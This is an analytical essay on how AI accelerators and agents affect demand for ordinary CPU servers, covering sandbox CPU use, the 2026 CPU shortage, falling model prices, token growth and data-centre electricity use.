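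Locking causes more trouble. Two payments from the same account can't both rely on the old balance, so the database must make one wait or start again. Sun and colleagues ran eight methods of handling such conflicts on a GPU. When many transactions conflicted, using fewer threads per group produced up to ten times the throughput, so the GPU did best with much of its parallelism unused. All eight methods ran on the GPU, so the tests don't show whether it would outperform a CPU database.

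Requests are also small and arrive one at a time. *High-Throughput Transaction Executions on Graphics Processors* (2011) reports that handling transactions one by one leaves a GPU badly underused, and proposes running them in bulk. But if a shop receives 1,000 orders a second and the GPU needs 10,000 to fill a batch, the first customer waits ten seconds. Meta's ad ranking also has to respond quickly, in about a tenth of a second, but each request includes thousands of advertisements to score, which is enough to form a batch.

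Web applications, which mostly pass small messages between services, have the same problems. Coordination code, which assigns work to machines, makes a series of decisions that depend on one another. In the GPU version of Presto, the program that plans each query still runs on a CPU.

AI may make it much cheaper to convert software to run on accelerators. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that tunes accelerator code in hours, a job that used to take experts weeks, and that raised one advertising model's throughput on Nvidia GPUs by over 60%. Similar tools could make it worthwhile to convert analytical jobs that are now too small to justify an engineer's time. They would help less with payments, which would still conflict with one another however cheap the code became.

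### Moving from x86 to Arm

Companies are also moving conventional software from x86 CPUs to Arm-based ones, which Nvidia and several hyperscalers make. The supplier changes, but the software still runs on general-purpose processors. Christopher and colleagues studied 38,156 code changes from Google's move to Arm. About 84% were to build and configuration files, and only 1% adapted the program code itself. Most software needed only recompiling (translating the same source code into another chip's instructions) and small fixes, which was much less work than engineers had expected. Google has converted about 30,000 of its more than 100,000 software packages. Moving a database to GPUs, by contrast, requires new algorithms.

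Nvidia can also gain from this move. Meta is installing Nvidia's Grace CPUs without GPUs and may install its Vera CPUs at scale in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Meta to double down on Nvidia's AI stack, including CPUs*. Those sales would take business from Intel and AMD but would not shrink general-purpose computing.

### How much conventional demand has gone

Nobody publishes how many CPU servers accelerators have made unnecessary. Unit sales of non-accelerated servers rose 16.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so any demand lost to accelerators was smaller than the growth in demand from other sources.

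If ranking and large analytical queries once made up 25% of conventional computing, and 20% of that work has moved to accelerators, the shift would have removed 5% of demand. Both percentages are guesses, and the second is probably too high because few commercial databases use GPUs. Buyers bought about 4 million non-accelerated servers in that quarter, so a 5% loss would be roughly 200,000 machines, a little over a third of the 570,000 by which sales grew in a year. The real loss is more likely 1% to 5%, mostly at a few companies that rank advertisements and posts for billions of people.

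## Do AI agents increase the demand for ordinary processors?

Accelerators have probably taken no more than 5% of the demand for ordinary servers, and AI agents are now adding to that demand because they run ordinary software as they work. Suppliers and researchers disagree about how much agents add. AMD expects data centres to move towards one CPU for every accelerator, while researchers who measure agents at work mostly find idle CPUs.

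### One task, step by step

A programmer might ask an agent to find out why a website rejects some valid postcodes. A program called a harness passes the request to the model, carries out the model's instructions and sends back the results. Commands run in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine or container where the agent's mistakes can't damage anything else.

| Step | What happens | Main chip |
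|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model reads the request and decides where to look | Accelerator |
| 2 | A cloud service starts a sandbox and copies the website's code into it | CPU |
| 3 | Search commands find the postcode check, and the harness reads that file | CPU |
| 4 | The agent queries a database of past orders and opens a web page on postcode formats | CPU, often another company's |
| 5 | The model reads all this and writes a correction | Accelerator |
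| 6 | The sandbox runs the website's tests | CPU |
| 7 | The model reads the test results and either tries again or reports back | Accelerator |

Steps 3 to 7 repeat until the tests pass. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), coding agents repeated this loop an average of 7 to 37 times, depending on the type of problem. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports about 14 model calls and 25 tool calls per request across ten agent applications.

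An agent mostly uses the two kinds of chip in turn. The sandbox has to stay open while the model writes, because it holds the edited files and any programs still running. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the service Amazon built to run such sandboxes, reports that in a sample of coding work, a sandbox was waiting for the model's next instruction 74% to 91% of the time it was open.

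Some of the CPU steps run outside data centres. Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding agents, often run their commands on the programmer's computer. When they do, they add accelerator work to the data centre but hardly any CPU work.

### How much CPU time and energy agents use

Tools running on CPUs can take up to 90.6% of an AI agent's time, and CPUs can use 44% of the energy, according to *The Great Rebalance*, an article by the market-research firm TrendForce. Both figures come from *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025), which profiled five agent systems on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU. Wang works at Intel, and Raj did the research as an intern there.

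The 90.6% figure comes from a system that answers questions from a 305-gigabyte collection of documents. Its retrieval program compared each question with every passage, which took six to eight seconds, and a language model then wrote the answer in less than half a second. An index would have avoided most of those comparisons, but the researchers chose exact search because it gives better answers.

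The 44% comes from a different system, which searches the web, shortens the pages it finds and passes them to a model. When the researchers ran 128 requests at once, the CPU used 1,807 of the 4,114 joules measured. With a single request, its share was 20%. They took these readings on another machine, with a 64-core AMD CPU and an H200 GPU, and subtracted the power that each chip draws when idle. Including idle power would push the CPU's share towards 50%, because the two idle figures were almost equal. The CPU's share was higher because the system shortened the pages with an older, non-neural method that runs on CPUs, although a small model on the GPU could have done that job.

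In a later version of the paper, Raj and colleagues repeated the energy test on a machine that pairs Nvidia's Grace CPU with an H200. The CPU's share was 61% for document retrieval. For a coding agent, it was 10% to 16% with up to eight requests at a time, rising to 33% with 128. The coding figures are probably more useful here, because coding agents seem to account for much of the recent growth in AI spending.

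Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the power use of a whole server, including its fans and power supplies. The server had two Nvidia GPUs and two Intel CPUs, so it already had one CPU per accelerator. While an agent using a 27-billion-parameter model worked through 50 coding tasks, one at a time, the server drew 1,406 watts on average, of which the GPUs used 55.9% and the CPUs 23.7%.

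The CPUs took nearly the same share of the power, about 23.5%, when the model solved maths problems without tools as when it used them. They also drew about 340 watts when the server was answering ordinary chat messages. Most of the CPU power therefore went to keeping two large processors switched on and feeding the GPUs. The result covers one server and one model, and an agent that ran heavier tools might show a bigger difference.

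Time is an even poorer guide to CPU work than energy, because a tool call can be slow without computing anything. Choi and colleagues, who separated local work from waiting, found that local tools took 62% of the time in document retrieval, 39% in coding and 10.5% in web search, where nearly half of the time was spent waiting for outside web services. *TraceLab* (2026), a record of real sessions with Claude and Codex, reports an average tool call of 16.8 seconds. For Claude, calls of more than a minute made up 4.9% of tool calls but 92% of tool-call time. Some of those long calls are questions to the user or jobs handed to another agent, and the CPU has almost nothing to do until the reply arrives.

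While computing, a tool often uses one core or slightly more. *AgentLens* (2026) reports averages of 1.01 to 1.34 cores during tool calls for four agent systems, and a higher average for at least one other system. The sandbox does very little between calls. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, found that sandbox CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time.

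These measurements allow a rough estimate of how many CPU cores one accelerator's agents keep busy:

$$\text{busy cores} \approx \text{agents} \times \text{share of time in tools} \times \text{cores in use during a tool call}$$

Park and colleagues ran 32 agent sessions at once on one H100, about as many as it could handle. Tools took 13% to 48% of the time in their tests. At 1.01 to 1.34 cores per call, the 32 sessions would keep between 4 and 21 cores busy, though more CPU-intensive agent software would need more. Large server CPUs now have 128 to 256 cores, so even at the top of that range, one 128-core CPU could support six H100s.

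Operators have to buy enough capacity for peak demand, not just average demand. *Beyond Energy* (2026) allots each agent 1.5 logical cores, based on observed use. At that rate, 32 agents get 48 logical cores, which is 24 physical cores on most Intel and AMD server chips, where each physical core appears to software as two logical ones. That is still a small part of a CPU.

The number of busy cores per accelerator should grow as accelerators improve, because tool calls pile up when the model responds faster. When Choi and colleagues gave a coding agent's tools two cores and made the model respond three times more slowly, the tools hit their CPU limit in 41% of the periods measured, down from 78%. An accelerator that could serve five times as many agents as an H100 would need 21 to 103 busy cores on the formula above, and 103 cores is most of a large CPU. One CPU per accelerator could therefore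 make sense for agents that use tools heavily, but the measurements so far suggest that much less is needed.

### Test environments for training

Agents also need CPUs during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each coding attempt needs a sandbox for the model to work in and usually a second one to run the tests, so that the model can't tamper with its score.

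Amazon's service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026, or about 26,000 per run. But Yan and colleagues estimate that, at Amazon's list prices, renting the sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as renting the GPUs. In a sample of 198 sandboxes from several teams, the software used 10.5% of the CPU capacity and 1.9% of the memory reserved for it.

In one set of tests, each run used 16 GPUs and had 128 attempts in progress, with two logical cores reserved for each attempt. That is 16 logical cores, or 8 physical ones, per GPU, plus some for marking. A single 128-core CPU could have held the sandboxes for all 128 attempts.

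Memory limited the number of sandboxes more than processing did. Some of Amazon's machines had enough cores for 46 sandboxes but only enough memory for 21. If 21 sandboxes used a tenth of their reserved capacity, they would keep between four and five of the machine's 96 logical cores busy. A company in that position buys more servers as it runs more agents, even though the agents need very little extra computation.

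Better software might reduce agents' demand for ordinary processors. Park and colleagues calculated that if a cloud customer closed each sandbox as soon as a tool finished, running the sandboxes would cost 65% less, but saving and restoring their contents so often would raise the total bill to 4.9 times the cost of leaving them open. If saving and restoring were nearly free, the bill could fall to about a third of that cost. Companies may therefore be buying some of their servers for agents only because the software is immature.

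Amazon's runs trained a fairly small model on coding tasks, and other training may need far more CPU work. Wong and Patel (2026), in *CPUs are Back*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, give physics simulations and the checking of synthetic data as examples. They also describe Microsoft's Fairwater site, which serves OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage stands beside a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, a ratio of about one to six. That is much higher than Amazon's sandbox costs suggest, but the smaller building also stores and prepares petabytes of data, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of its power goes to that work.

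### Host CPUs, CPU racks and the one-to-one ratio

Data centres use CPUs for AI in two places. Host CPUs sit inside accelerated servers and supply the accelerators with data, while separate CPU racks run agents' sandboxes and tools. In its sales figures, IDC presumably counts a host CPU as part of an accelerated server and a machine in a CPU rack as a non-accelerated server.

The ratio of host CPUs to accelerators is fairly stable. According to Wong and Patel, Nvidia's newest design has one CPU for every two GPUs, while recent designs from AMD, Amazon and Google have one for every four accelerators. In AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026), an executive said that chatbots use one CPU for every four to eight GPUs and that agents were moving the ratio towards one to one. He expected the extra CPUs to come in new racks beside the GPU racks, and warned customers against simply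 adding processors to their GPU servers. TrendForce expects a ratio of CPUs to GPUs between one to one and one to two.

Chip counts are only a rough measure of CPU demand because server CPUs vary so much in size. Nvidia's Vera has 88 cores and AMD's largest server CPU has 256, so one data centre could have nearly three times as many cores per accelerator as another, even if both have one CPU per accelerator.

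Arm estimates that a traditional AI data centre needs about 30 million CPU cores per gigawatt and that one built for agents will need 120 million per gigawatt, TrendForce reports. Arm's new chip has 136 cores and draws 300 watts, according to *Supermicro and Arm advance compute for the agentic AI era*, a post by Ramachandran on Arm's website. With these chips, 30 million cores would take about 221,000 chips and draw 66 megawatts, or 6.6% of the gigawatt. For 120 million cores, the figures would be about 882,000 chips and 265 megawatts, over a quarter of the gigawatt. Neither power figure includes memory or cooling.

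If each accelerator needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the building, a gigawatt supports roughly 500,000 of them. Arm's estimates then work out to 60 cores per accelerator now and 240 in future. The future figure amounts to nearly two of Arm's chips per accelerator. It is more than ten times the 4 to 21 busy cores estimated above for an H100, and more than twice the highest estimate for an accelerator five times as capable. Arm may be assuming that agents will run much heavier tools, or it may be counting the databases and business programs that agents call on. It also has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

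A site with a fixed power supply would also have to run fewer accelerators to add CPUs. The extra 200 megawatts in Arm's estimate would power about 100,000 accelerators, a fifth of the total. An operator would give those up only if the rest were losing a lot of time waiting for CPUs.

### What one to one means in dollars

Accelerators cost much more than CPUs, so a one-to-one ratio would not mean equal spending on the two. The footnotes to AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026) list the company's two largest server chips at $11,988 and $14,904 and Intel's comparable chip at $13,955, apparently per processor. Huang estimates $30 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt. Spread over 500,000 accelerators, that is $60,000 each, including networking and some host CPUs.

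A CPU in a rack also needs memory, storage, a network connection and a case. The table assumes these double the price, so a $15,000 processor becomes a $30,000 server. That is a guess, and high memory prices could easily make it too low.

| CPUs for every eight accelerators | Eight accelerators | CPUs alone | Complete CPU servers | Accelerator dollars per dollar of CPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
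| 1 | $480,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | 16 |
| 2 | $480,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 8 |
| 8 | $480,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 | 2 |

If the whole industry bought one CPU per accelerator at these prices, it would still spend twice as much on accelerators as on CPU servers. That is far below the ten to one that would count as dwarfing, so AI could not dwarf general-purpose computing, measured by hardware spending, even if all non-AI work on CPU servers stopped.

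Amazon's experience is closest to the other end of the table. Its sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as its GPUs, compared with the 6% implied by the top row. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon's figures use rental prices and leave out host CPUs.

### The CPU shortage of 2026

CPUs became hard to get. Wong and Patel wrote in February that Intel had seen an unexpected rise in data-centre demand late in 2025, had run down its stock and was prioritising server chips over PC chips in its factories. AI laboratories were running out of CPUs for reinforcement learning and competing with cloud providers for ordinary x86 servers. TrendForce reported that Intel and AMD both raised prices on some server processors towards the end of the first quarter.

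Supply was part of the problem. Intel planned two new server chips for 2026 on its most advanced manufacturing process, but TrendForce expected poor yields (the share of chips that work) to delay mass production, possibly until 2027. Delays at the largest traditional supplier can raise prices even without much new demand.

AI can also raise CPU sales without agents. Cloud companies are replacing millions of Intel servers they bought during the pandemic, because new processors can do the same work with less than a fifth of the power, and the companies can use the saved power to run accelerators. The new machines are ordinary servers running ordinary software, but Wong and Patel argue that the accelerators' need for electricity gives operators a reason to buy them. This replacement may explain some of the growth that suppliers attribute to agents.

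AMD has the strongest sales figures. Its data-centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter, up 97% from a year earlier, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. AMD had expected its server sales to grow by more than 80%, but its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had each more than doubled. She said cloud providers had added a lot of capacity for agents, which were "quickly becoming the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud".

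AMD's sales doubled, growing much faster than the number of ordinary servers sold, which rose 16.7% in the year to the second quarter. Much of AMD's growth must therefore have come from higher prices, larger chips and customers it took from Intel. Some of its processors also go into accelerated servers. OpenAI, for example, chose AMD's current generation as the host CPU for its first custom accelerator systems.

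Nvidia and Arm began selling standalone server CPUs for the first time in March 2026. Nvidia started offering its Vera CPU without GPUs, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Oracle among the early partners. Arm, which had licensed its designs for 35 years, announced its own processor, the AGI CPU, with Meta and OpenAI as launch partners. Nvidia, Arm and AMD now have designs for CPU-only racks, and AMD's holds up to 144 processors.

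These launches show what suppliers expect, not what customers have bought. Most of the servers the manufacturer Supermicro is building around Arm's chip won't reach production until 2027, according to Ramachandran, so they can't have contributed much to demand in 2026.

Buyers may also be ordering ahead of need, as IDC's analysts thought. AMD reported record "sell-through" to businesses, meaning sales that reach the final customer. This is some evidence against ordering ahead, because the chips weren't just collecting in distributors' warehouses, but some customers may still have bought next year's servers this year.

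Buyers took about 570,000 more non-accelerated servers in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before. If each could hold 21 of Amazon's coding sandboxes, like the memory-limited machines that Yan and colleagues describe, the extra servers could hold about 12 million sandboxes at once. That seems like a lot for a technology whose users often run the tools on their own laptops. Either companies are building well ahead of need, or something other than agents' tools is causing much of the growth.

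Nearly all the predictions of a one-to-one ratio come from companies that sell CPUs or from analysts quoting them. AMD used the same argument to raise its forecast for the CPU market in 2030. But the shortage and price rises are stronger evidence than the forecasts, and SemiAnalysis, which reported that laboratories were short of CPUs, sells research, not processors. Agents have probably raised demand for ordinary servers noticeably, though by much less than AMD's sales growth suggests.

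### Software that agents write and use

Agents could also add CPU work by writing software that keeps running after they finish. Wong and Patel name "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and a model writes it, as one of the two main drivers of CPU demand, along with reinforcement learning. They don't separate the CPU time used while the agent writes the program from the time the program uses afterwards.

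The second could be much larger. The average coding task that Luo and colleagues measured used 2,989 kilojoules, equivalent to about 35 minutes on two GPUs drawing a combined 1,406 watts. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs roughly $2.40. Suppose an agent needs the equivalent of 20 such tasks, or about $50 of GPU time, to build a small program that tracks a company's office keys. Reserving half a CPU core for the program all year, at 10 cents per core-hour, would cost $438. Each year of running the program would therefore cost about nine times as much as writing it.

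But a program like that is idle almost all the time. If it handles 1,000 requests a day and each takes 33 milliseconds of a core, it needs 3.3 core-hours a year, or 33 cents' worth. Many cloud services start a program only when a request arrives and charge for the time it runs. So the key tracker could need $438 of CPU time a year or 33 cents, depending mostly on how the company hosts it.

Counts of new software are hard to interpret. When the data company Databricks announced in May 2025 that it would buy Neon, a database service, it said that AI agents had created more than 80% of the databases on Neon. The figure shows that agents were already setting up infrastructure in large numbers on one service popular with them. It is weak evidence about CPU use, because Neon shuts down databases that nobody is using, and a million idle databases might need less processing than one that serves a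 busy shop.

New programs may also replace old ones, and people have limited time to use either. Agents can make existing software faster too. Meta's KernelEvolve does this for accelerator code, and a similar tool could cut the CPU time of a slow website. No good public estimate of the net effect exists, but it is probably small so far compared with the servers that companies buy for existing software.

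Agents also use existing software. A person looking for a flight might open five web pages, while an agent might open 50, and each page needs a web server and perhaps a database query. Wong and Patel say that Amazon and Microsoft are buying large numbers of CPUs to handle this extra traffic. A good deal of the traffic is repetitive. In one commercial search application studied by Chang and colleagues, 27% of the distinct queries came up more than once, and those accounted for 67% of all search calls. Reusing stored answers could avoid much of that work.

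### Agents' CPUs and the dividing line

Every CPU rack that a company buys for agents makes it harder for AI to dwarf general-purpose computing by hardware, and easier by purpose.

In the second quarter, accelerated servers brought in $114.9 billion and non-accelerated ones $51.4 billion, a ratio of 2.2 to one. If agents caused all of the 570,000-unit growth in non-accelerated servers, they accounted for $7.4 billion of those sales, at about $13,000 per server. Counting that as AI spending raises the ratio to 2.8 to one, or $122.3 billion against $44.0 billion. The true ratio could be higher if companies also run agents on servers they would have bought anyway, but the evidence on idle sandboxes and early ordering suggests that it is lower.

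There may be no right way to classify some servers as AI or general-purpose. The database of past orders in the postcode example existed before the agent, and the shop's staff also use it. If agents come to send half of its queries and the shop buys a second server to keep up, AI is the reason for the purchase, but the new server runs the same database software as the old one and handles queries from both staff and agents.

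## Do cheaper models reduce the computing that AI needs?

The costs given so far for a summary or an agent's repair job are snapshots, and the price of running a model has been falling very fast. If next year's summary needs a tenth of the computing, companies may have ordered far too many accelerators, unless people ask for ten times as many summaries. The computing that inference needs is the product of four factors:

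$$\text{computing} = \text{users} \times \text{calls per user} \times \text{tokens per call} \times \text{computing per token}$$

Cheaper models shrink the last factor, so the total falls only if the other three factors together grow more slowly than the last one shrinks. The formula leaves out training and research, which took about half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025.

Users, calls and tokens per call have all grown. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Calls per user are harder to track, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. An agent can also turn one request into dozens of calls.

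The best public record of tokens per call comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026) reports that the average prompt there grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and the average answer from about 150 to 400. Programming caused most of the growth in prompt length. Prompts about code often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts for other purposes changed little in length, so features like the summary button probably added little to the average.

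If ChatGPT's users had changed their habits as much as OpenRouter's customers did, eight times as many users would each have sent nearly four times as many tokens per call. Even with no increase in calls per user, that would have multiplied total tokens by 31. Computing per token would have had to fall by a factor of 31 in about two years to keep total computing level.

### How fast the price has fallen

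*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

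The price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

That premium is one reason price, cost and computing can move separately. Price is what the customer pays, cost is what the operator pays for chips and electricity, and computing is the work the chips do. A company that cuts its gross margin from 60% to 20% halves its price, even if its cost and computing stay the same. Cost can also fall while the computing stays the same, as it did when the rent for an H100 dropped from about $8 an hour in 2023 to $3 in 2025.

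Roodman and Bye describe the 13-fold annual price drop as six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. They seem to be comparing logarithmic rates, in which case the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 a year. The remaining factor of eight or nine must then come from more efficient models, better software and lower profit margins.

The 13-fold figure also follows the cheapest model that can reach the score, and most customers don't buy that model. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for how capable each model was. The index fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026, but it didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which depends on how many tokens a model uses to finish, and couldn't establish a decline. That test was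 weak because all its token counts came from the summer of 2026.

Customers have mostly used the falling prices to buy better models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that models as capable as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper, yet the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed. A later version of the study, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, found that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

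Prices have risen at the top of the market. *There's not enough AI*, by the investor Tunguz, notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that token prices halved every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but finds no such pace among the most expensive models. Demand for accelerators depends on which models people use, so the 13-fold figure greatly overstates how much the computing needed for an average request has fallen.

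### Where the savings come from

Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which is called distillation, or build a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, does 63% less arithmetic per token than a model that uses 100 billion.

Developers can also store each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes, and an H200 GPU needs about 42 milliseconds to read them once. At 4 bits, it needs about 10. Rounding the weights loses some accuracy, and a model already at 4 bits can shrink by at most another factor of four, to one bit per weight.

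Batching spreads each reading of the weights over many users. Operators can save much more on agents by reusing stored computation. Suppose a coding agent starts with a 20,000-token prompt, adds 1,000 tokens at each step and calls the model 20 times. The agent sends the whole history every time, so the model receives 590,000 input tokens in total. If the server caches the history it has already processed, it processes only 39,000 of them, about a fifteenth. Companies that sell model access pass on part of this saving by charging much less for cached tokens.

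Better chips also help. Google said its newest AI chips deliver up to twice the performance per watt, according to PC Gamer. A company that moved from 100 billion to 37 billion active parameters, from 16 bits to 8, and to a chip twice as efficient would cut its energy per token nearly elevenfold. It could make these changes only once, so it would need to find other savings the following year.

### How many tokens

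Google has published the longest series of token totals, covering all its products and the developers who pay to use its models.

| Date | Google's tokens a month | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 9.7 trillion | |
| April 2025 | 480 trillion | 49-fold |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | 2.0-fold |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 1.3-fold |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 2.5-fold |

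Google's newest figure covers only outside developers. They sent 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tunguz, and nearly 32 billion a year later, according to Rijo, a 4.6-fold increase. The later rate comes to almost 1,400 trillion tokens a month, slightly more than Google processed in total in October 2025. Other companies disclose less. Microsoft said it processed over 100 trillion tokens in the first three months of 2025, five times as many as a year earlier.

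The Decoder objected that Google's totals mostly reflect computing effort and are a poor measure of how much people use the products. Computing effort is what matters here, but tokens are a poor unit for it. If Google counts cached tokens in full, the coding agent above would add 590,000 tokens to the total but require only as much computing as a small fraction of that many uncached tokens. A token from a small model also counts the same as a token from a large one.

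### When does a lower price raise the total?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worth burning coal in industries that had never used it before. The same could happen with tokens. Economists measure the response with price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If price and computing per token both fall by a factor of $k$ and the elasticity is $\varepsilon$, then

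$$\text{total computing changes by a factor of } k^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

so the total rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. With a 13-fold fall:

| Elasticity | Tokens | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.2 times as many | 0.09 of the old level |
| 0.5 | 3.6 times as many | 0.28 of the old level |
| 1 | 13 times as many | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 17 times as many | 1.3 times the old level |
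| 1.5 | 47 times as many | 3.6 times the old level |

The estimates vary widely. The first row comes from *State of AI*, which compared models on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. This comparison is probably a poor guide to what happens when prices fall, because more expensive models are usually better, and the difference in quality hides the effect of price.

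Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell the same model at different prices, which change from day to day. They found an elasticity just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut by one seller raised the number of tokens it sold by slightly more than 1%. But customers can switch between sellers of the same model without using more tokens in total, so the whole market must respond less than that. Demirer and colleagues concluded that falling prices were unlikely to raise total computing in the short run.

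Their method can't capture slower responses. A company that builds a new product because tokens have become cheap might take a year to do it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that lower costs make work worthwhile that wasn't before. Both elasticity estimates also depend heavily on OpenRouter, which handled about 100 trillion tokens in 2025, or 3% of what Google processed in a single month of 2026.

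Elsworth and colleagues at Google calculated that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, while Google's monthly tokens grew 49-fold over almost the same period. If the energy used per token had fallen 33-fold across all of Google, total energy use would have risen by about half, implying an elasticity of roughly 1.1. The real increase was probably larger, because the median falls sharply once most prompts go to a smaller model, even if long, energy-intensive prompts use as much energy as before.

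However, this does not show that the elasticity is 1.1, because much of the growth came from Google adding free summaries to its search engine, where users never saw a price. Better models and more advertising also attract users at any price. Use seems to have grown mostly for reasons other than cheaper tokens, though cheaper tokens made the growth affordable.

Total AI computing hasn't fallen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times. The second figure is higher because it accounts for memory and the links between chips, which often limit agents more than arithmetic does.

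Cloud companies are also short of capacity. Tunguz quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting demand to exceed supply through 2027. While the shortage lasts, a more efficient model doesn't leave accelerators idle, because the operator can sell the time it frees to a waiting customer. Whether efficiency reduces demand can't be properly tested until supply catches up.

### The DeepSeek scare of January 2025

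In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best at the time. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts R1's inference cost at roughly a tenth of prevailing rates. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Investors reasoned that if good models needed so little computing, AI companies would buy far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took almost $600 billion off its market value.

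Spending on AI infrastructure then doubled in 2025. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had invoked Jevons as the shares were falling, and *Photons = Tokens* attributes "an explosion of demand" to cheaper tokens. The investors who expected less spending were clearly wrong, at least over the next two years. It is much less certain that cheaper tokens explain the increase, because Microsoft and Meta had announced large budgets for 2025 before the shares fell. Both companies kept to their budgets afterwards, and Meta raised its own in April.

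DeepSeek lowered prices. Zhu's index fell sharply in February 2025, when R1 and OpenAI's cheap o3-mini entered it, and that month and one other account for half of the index's decline over 19 months. But customers kept using expensive models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of similar intelligence but never accounted for more than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. The investors might have been right if buyers had cared only about price.

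### Why electricity use stayed flat from 2010 to 2018

Ordinary data centres are the best precedent for expecting efficiency gains to largely offset growth in demand. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that computing in the world's data centres rose about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only about 6%, to 205 TWh. Energy per unit of computing must have fallen by a factor of six, or about 20% a year.

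They named several causes. Server processors became more efficient and drew less power when idle, and storage drives held far more data per watt. Virtualisation, which lets one physical server act as several, allowed operators to run programs on shared servers when each had previously occupied a mostly idle machine. Companies also moved their software from small server rooms to hyperscale data centres, which use much less electricity for cooling.

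AI operators have much less of this kind of waste to remove. In Google's measurements of Gemini, idle machines and building overheads together used less than a fifth of the energy. Smaller operators probably waste more. According to a figure cited in *Photons = Tokens*, GPU clusters reach 45% to 55% of their theoretical speed, so even perfect use would only about double their output.

AI capacity is also growing far faster than data-centre computing did from 2010 to 2018, when growth of about 26% a year let chips and operators keep up. AI capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, so to hold electricity use flat, the accelerators added each year would have to be efficient enough to raise the computing per watt of the whole stock 2.6-fold. Google's newest chips do at most twice as much per watt as the previous generation. Cheaper models don't reduce the efficiency gain needed, because operators have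 been using the freed chips to serve more requests.

The flat period in data centre electricity use seems to be over. The International Energy Agency's estimate of 415 TWh for 2024 is about double the 2018 figure, though the two come from different methods. For electricity use to flatten again, growth in AI capacity would have to slow to roughly the pace of the 2010s, perhaps because of a shortage of money or power stations. Efficiency gains could then quickly offset that growth, since models have been improving much faster than servers did.

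### Features that run on phones and PCs

Some AI work can run outside data centres. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU, the kind people buy for games, trail the best models overall by a year or less.

Phones have to use smaller models. Apple's on-device model, for instance, has about 3 billion parameters, which take up 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Assuming a phone reads its memory at 60 gigabytes a second, it could write at most 40 tokens a second, so the 500-token customer summary would take at least 12 seconds. That is slow for someone watching the screen but fine for sorting notifications in the background.

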